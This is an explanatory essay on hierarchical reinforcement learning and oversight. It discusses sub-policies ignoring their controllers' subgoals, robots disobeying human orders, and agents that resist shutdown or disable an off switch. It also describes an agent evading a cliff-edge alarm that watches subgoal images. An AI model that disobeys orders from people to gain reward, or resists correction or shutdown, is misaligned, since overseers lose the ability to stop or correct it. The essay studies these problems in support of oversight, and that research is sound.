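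The images omit information even when the sub-policy follows the controller. A still picture of a walking robot can't show how fast it should go, although the underlying subgoal probably specifies a speed. Director's controller sets a new subgoal every 8 steps but often picks one that would take much longer to reach, so the image shows roughly where the agent is heading rather than where it will be 8 steps later. In one maze, the controller used fewer intermediate subgoals as the sub-policy became more skilled, so the images showed less of the route.

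If the sub-policy also earns the task reward, the subgoal becomes a worse guide to what the agent will do. An observer also needs to know where the points are, how far away they are and how much they count. Suppose a program raises an alarm whenever a subgoal image shows the edge of a cliff. A sub-policy that earns only the goal reward has little incentive to approach the cliff when given a different subgoal, unless the cliff is on the way. If the sub-policy also earns points and there is a coin at the edge, it may go there even when the subgoal image shows a safe path, so the alarm will not go off.

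The images would still help in an audit. If the image showed a safe path but the agent fell off the cliff, an investigator would know to look for the fault in the sub-policy rather than the controller's choice of subgoal. To catch the problem earlier, designers could also display the agent's actual state and check whether the agent was getting closer to the subgoal.

### When disobedience helps

Sometimes a sub-policy does better by ignoring its subgoal. If the Atari controller picks a patch of the screen and an enemy then moves into it, a sub-policy that also learns from the task reward can stay away.

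Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) formalized the case for disobedience in *Should Robots be Obedient?* Their robot uses a human's orders to infer what the human wants. Its *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward it earns compared with a robot that follows every order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so it must sometimes disobey to gain anything from its own judgement. Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational.

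Whether to follow a particular order depends on how likely it is to be right and on the harm from each kind of mistake. If p is the probability that the order is right, obedience is better when

p × (harm of ignoring a right order) > (1−p) × (harm of following a wrong order)

An agent should obey an order to stop on much weaker evidence than an order to do something dangerous. Suppose a delivery robot is told to wait at the kerb. If the order is right, ignoring it could cause a collision, with a harm of 100. If it is wrong, following it makes a parcel late, with a harm of 1. The robot should wait if there is more than about a 1% chance that the order is right. If the order is "cross now", following a wrong order could cause the collision, while ignoring a right one makes the parcel late, so the robot should obey only if it is more than about 99% sure that the order is right.

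A sub-policy that earns the task reward as well as a reward for following its controller tends to ignore orders that would lower the score. That helps if the controller has made a mistake. But someone may have given the order because the score leaves something out, and the task reward discourages the sub-policy from following it in that case too.

For example, the delivery robot's task reward might count only parcels, while the person who tells it to wait has seen a child near the road. If the robot ignores the order so that it can deliver more parcels, it is pursuing the wrong aim. Such cases may be common when people intervene. A well-trained controller already pursues the task reward, so people have most reason to override it when that reward leaves out something they care about.

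Milli and colleagues found a similar problem in simulations where the robot's model left out some things the human cared about. The robot obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that followed every order. When its model instead included things the human didn't care about, the robot obeyed more often than it would have with the correct model, and still did better than a fully obedient robot.

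Milli and colleagues also tried a safeguard. For the first ten orders, the robot obeys and checks whether each order makes sense under its model. If many don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This improved the results when the model was incomplete and did no harm otherwise. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

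### When deferring is in the agent's interest

An agent can also have a reason to defer without a separate reward for obedience. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot considering an action worth U to a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximise value for the human, but only the human knows U.

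Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that U is 1 and a 30% chance that it is −2. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 on average. If the robot waits, a human who makes no mistakes will allow the action only when U is 1, so waiting is worth 0.7. The table also shows what happens if the human sometimes chooses wrongly.

| Robot's belief about U | Human's error rate | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting |
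|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of 1, 30% chance of −2 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 70% chance of 1, 30% chance of −2 | 20% | 0.1 | 0.44 |
| 70% chance of 1, 30% chance of −2 | 50% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Certain that U is 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Certain that U is 1 | 20% | 1 | 0.8 |

The fixed error rates are a simplification, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. They prove more generally that a robot gains by waiting for a perfectly rational human if it is unsure whether U is positive or negative, but a robot that is certain of U does worse if it waits for a human who might make a mistake. Sometimes a robot should not wait. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

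A sub-policy with a mixed reward is in much the same position as the robot that is certain. Taking the key adds the same amount to its reward whatever the subgoal, so a new subgoal is not evidence that taking the key would be a mistake. *Corrigibility Transformation* notes that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that already tries to maximise the human's utility, and building such an agent is an unsolved problem. The sub-policy instead maximises a fixed mixture of points and goal reward.

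A sub-policy that uses subgoals as hints about where the reward is is more like the uncertain robot, but it has a reason to follow them only while it lacks a better source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their game, where a robot that could learn about U in some other way might disable the switch, find out, and then decide.

Later work found further limits. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues showed that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. A sub-policy that sees more recent screens than its controller has such information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's point that a robot with wrong assumptions about the human's values or rationality may still resist correction. Uncertainty about the goal therefore helps only if the agent is also right about how much the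 human's orders reveal.

### Formal and real authority

A person can have the right to make every decision and still control few of them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In its economic model, a subordinate proposes a project to a boss, who can always reject it. A boss who has learned enough about the projects picks the best one. A boss who knows too little about them approves the subordinate's proposal, so the subordinate in effect makes the decision.

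Suppose the boss is well informed half the time and the subordinate 60% of the time, independently of each other. The subordinate has real authority when only the subordinate is well informed, which happens in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cases. Aghion and Tirole show that a bonus linked to profit increases this share, because it gives the subordinate more incentive to investigate projects and the boss less incentive to check. If the figures change to 30% for the boss and 80% for the subordinate, the subordinate has real authority in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of cases.

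The bonus resembles a share of the task reward. In the model, a large enough bonus makes the subordinate always recommend the project that the boss would have chosen. The boss has less control but gets better proposals. This is an argument for the bonus only if profit is what the boss wants. If the boss also cares about safety and profit does not reflect it, the bonus gives more control to someone with a stronger incentive to neglect safety.

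If anything, the comparison overstates the controller's power, because the boss in the model can reject a proposal before anything happens, while the Atari controller can only set another subgoal and leave the sub-policy to act.

Demski and Garrabrant call the design problem *subsystem alignment*, which means ensuring that the parts of an agent do not work against one another. An agent that builds houses should not contain a part whose only goal is to build stairs. The part needs its own goal, but that goal should "point back" to the house. If the part were given the whole goal, it would become a second house-builder inside the first. A sub-policy that earns only the goal reward may behave like the stair-builder, and one that earns mostly task reward may behave like the second house-builder.

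They also warn against designs that work only if the parts are about equally capable. The example with the key has this weakness. At β = 0.7, the sub-policy earns more by staying in its patch if the key is 40 steps away, but more by leaving if the key is 20 steps away. If it learns a route that cuts the journey from 40 steps to 20, it has an incentive to leave a patch where it would previously have stayed, even though the controller and the reward formula haven't changed.

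### A bonus large enough to put the subgoal first

Designers can share the task reward with sub-policies and still give the subgoal priority. Yan and Lipton (2024) do this in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, using a mathematical model of training from human feedback. They assume people can reliably judge only short pieces of work, and ask whether those judgments are enough to train an agent whose full output is much longer.

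Their example is an essay. The controller chooses the arguments, and sub-policies write them out. Suppose there are 20 arguments of 100 words each, and a person can reliably rate up to 100 words at a time. The person rates each word between 0 and 1 for qualities such as style. The sub-policy earns these ratings as its task reward, plus a bonus κ if it ends with the argument it was told to make:

κ = max(2 × 20 × 100, C)

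The bonus is at least 4,000, and the ratings for the whole essay can add up to at most 2,000. But a bonus of 4,000 may still not be enough to make the sub-policy put its goal first. If a livelier style raised the ratings by 50 but added a 1% chance of missing the argument, the expected loss would be only 40, so the sub-policy would gain by taking the risk. The constant C is there to make the bonus large enough that the best sub-policy always achieves its goal. The sub-policy then picks the way of achieving it that earns the highest ratings.

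Yan and Lipton prove that an agent can learn from ratings of the short pieces alone. Its average shortfall relative to the best agent that always achieves its subgoals shrinks towards zero as training continues. With a standard learning algorithm for the sub-policies, 100 times as many essays reduce the average shortfall to about a tenth.

The result is weaker if people compare pieces instead of rating them. They may be able to say which of two paragraphs makes the same argument better, but this doesn't show which argument the essay needs, so they may have to compare outlines too. They can judge an outline by how well the current sub-policies would write it, which requires keeping track of the sub-policies' abilities, or by how good it would be if written perfectly. Imagining perfect writing is easier but makes learning slower. To halve the part of the error that depends on comparing paragraphs,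 the agent then needs about 16 times as many of those comparisons, instead of the 4 times it needs when people judge outlines by the current sub-policies.

The guarantee depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that some sub-policy can achieve every subgoal with certainty. If a subgoal is impossible, only the task reward affects the sub-policy's choices, as under the null option. The second is that the designers already have a good way to turn the controller's choices into subgoals. Yan and Lipton acknowledge that the trained agent is only as good as those subgoals. A sub-policy with such a large bonus will carry out a bad outline as faithfully as a good one, so the person at the top has to notice when the outline is bad.
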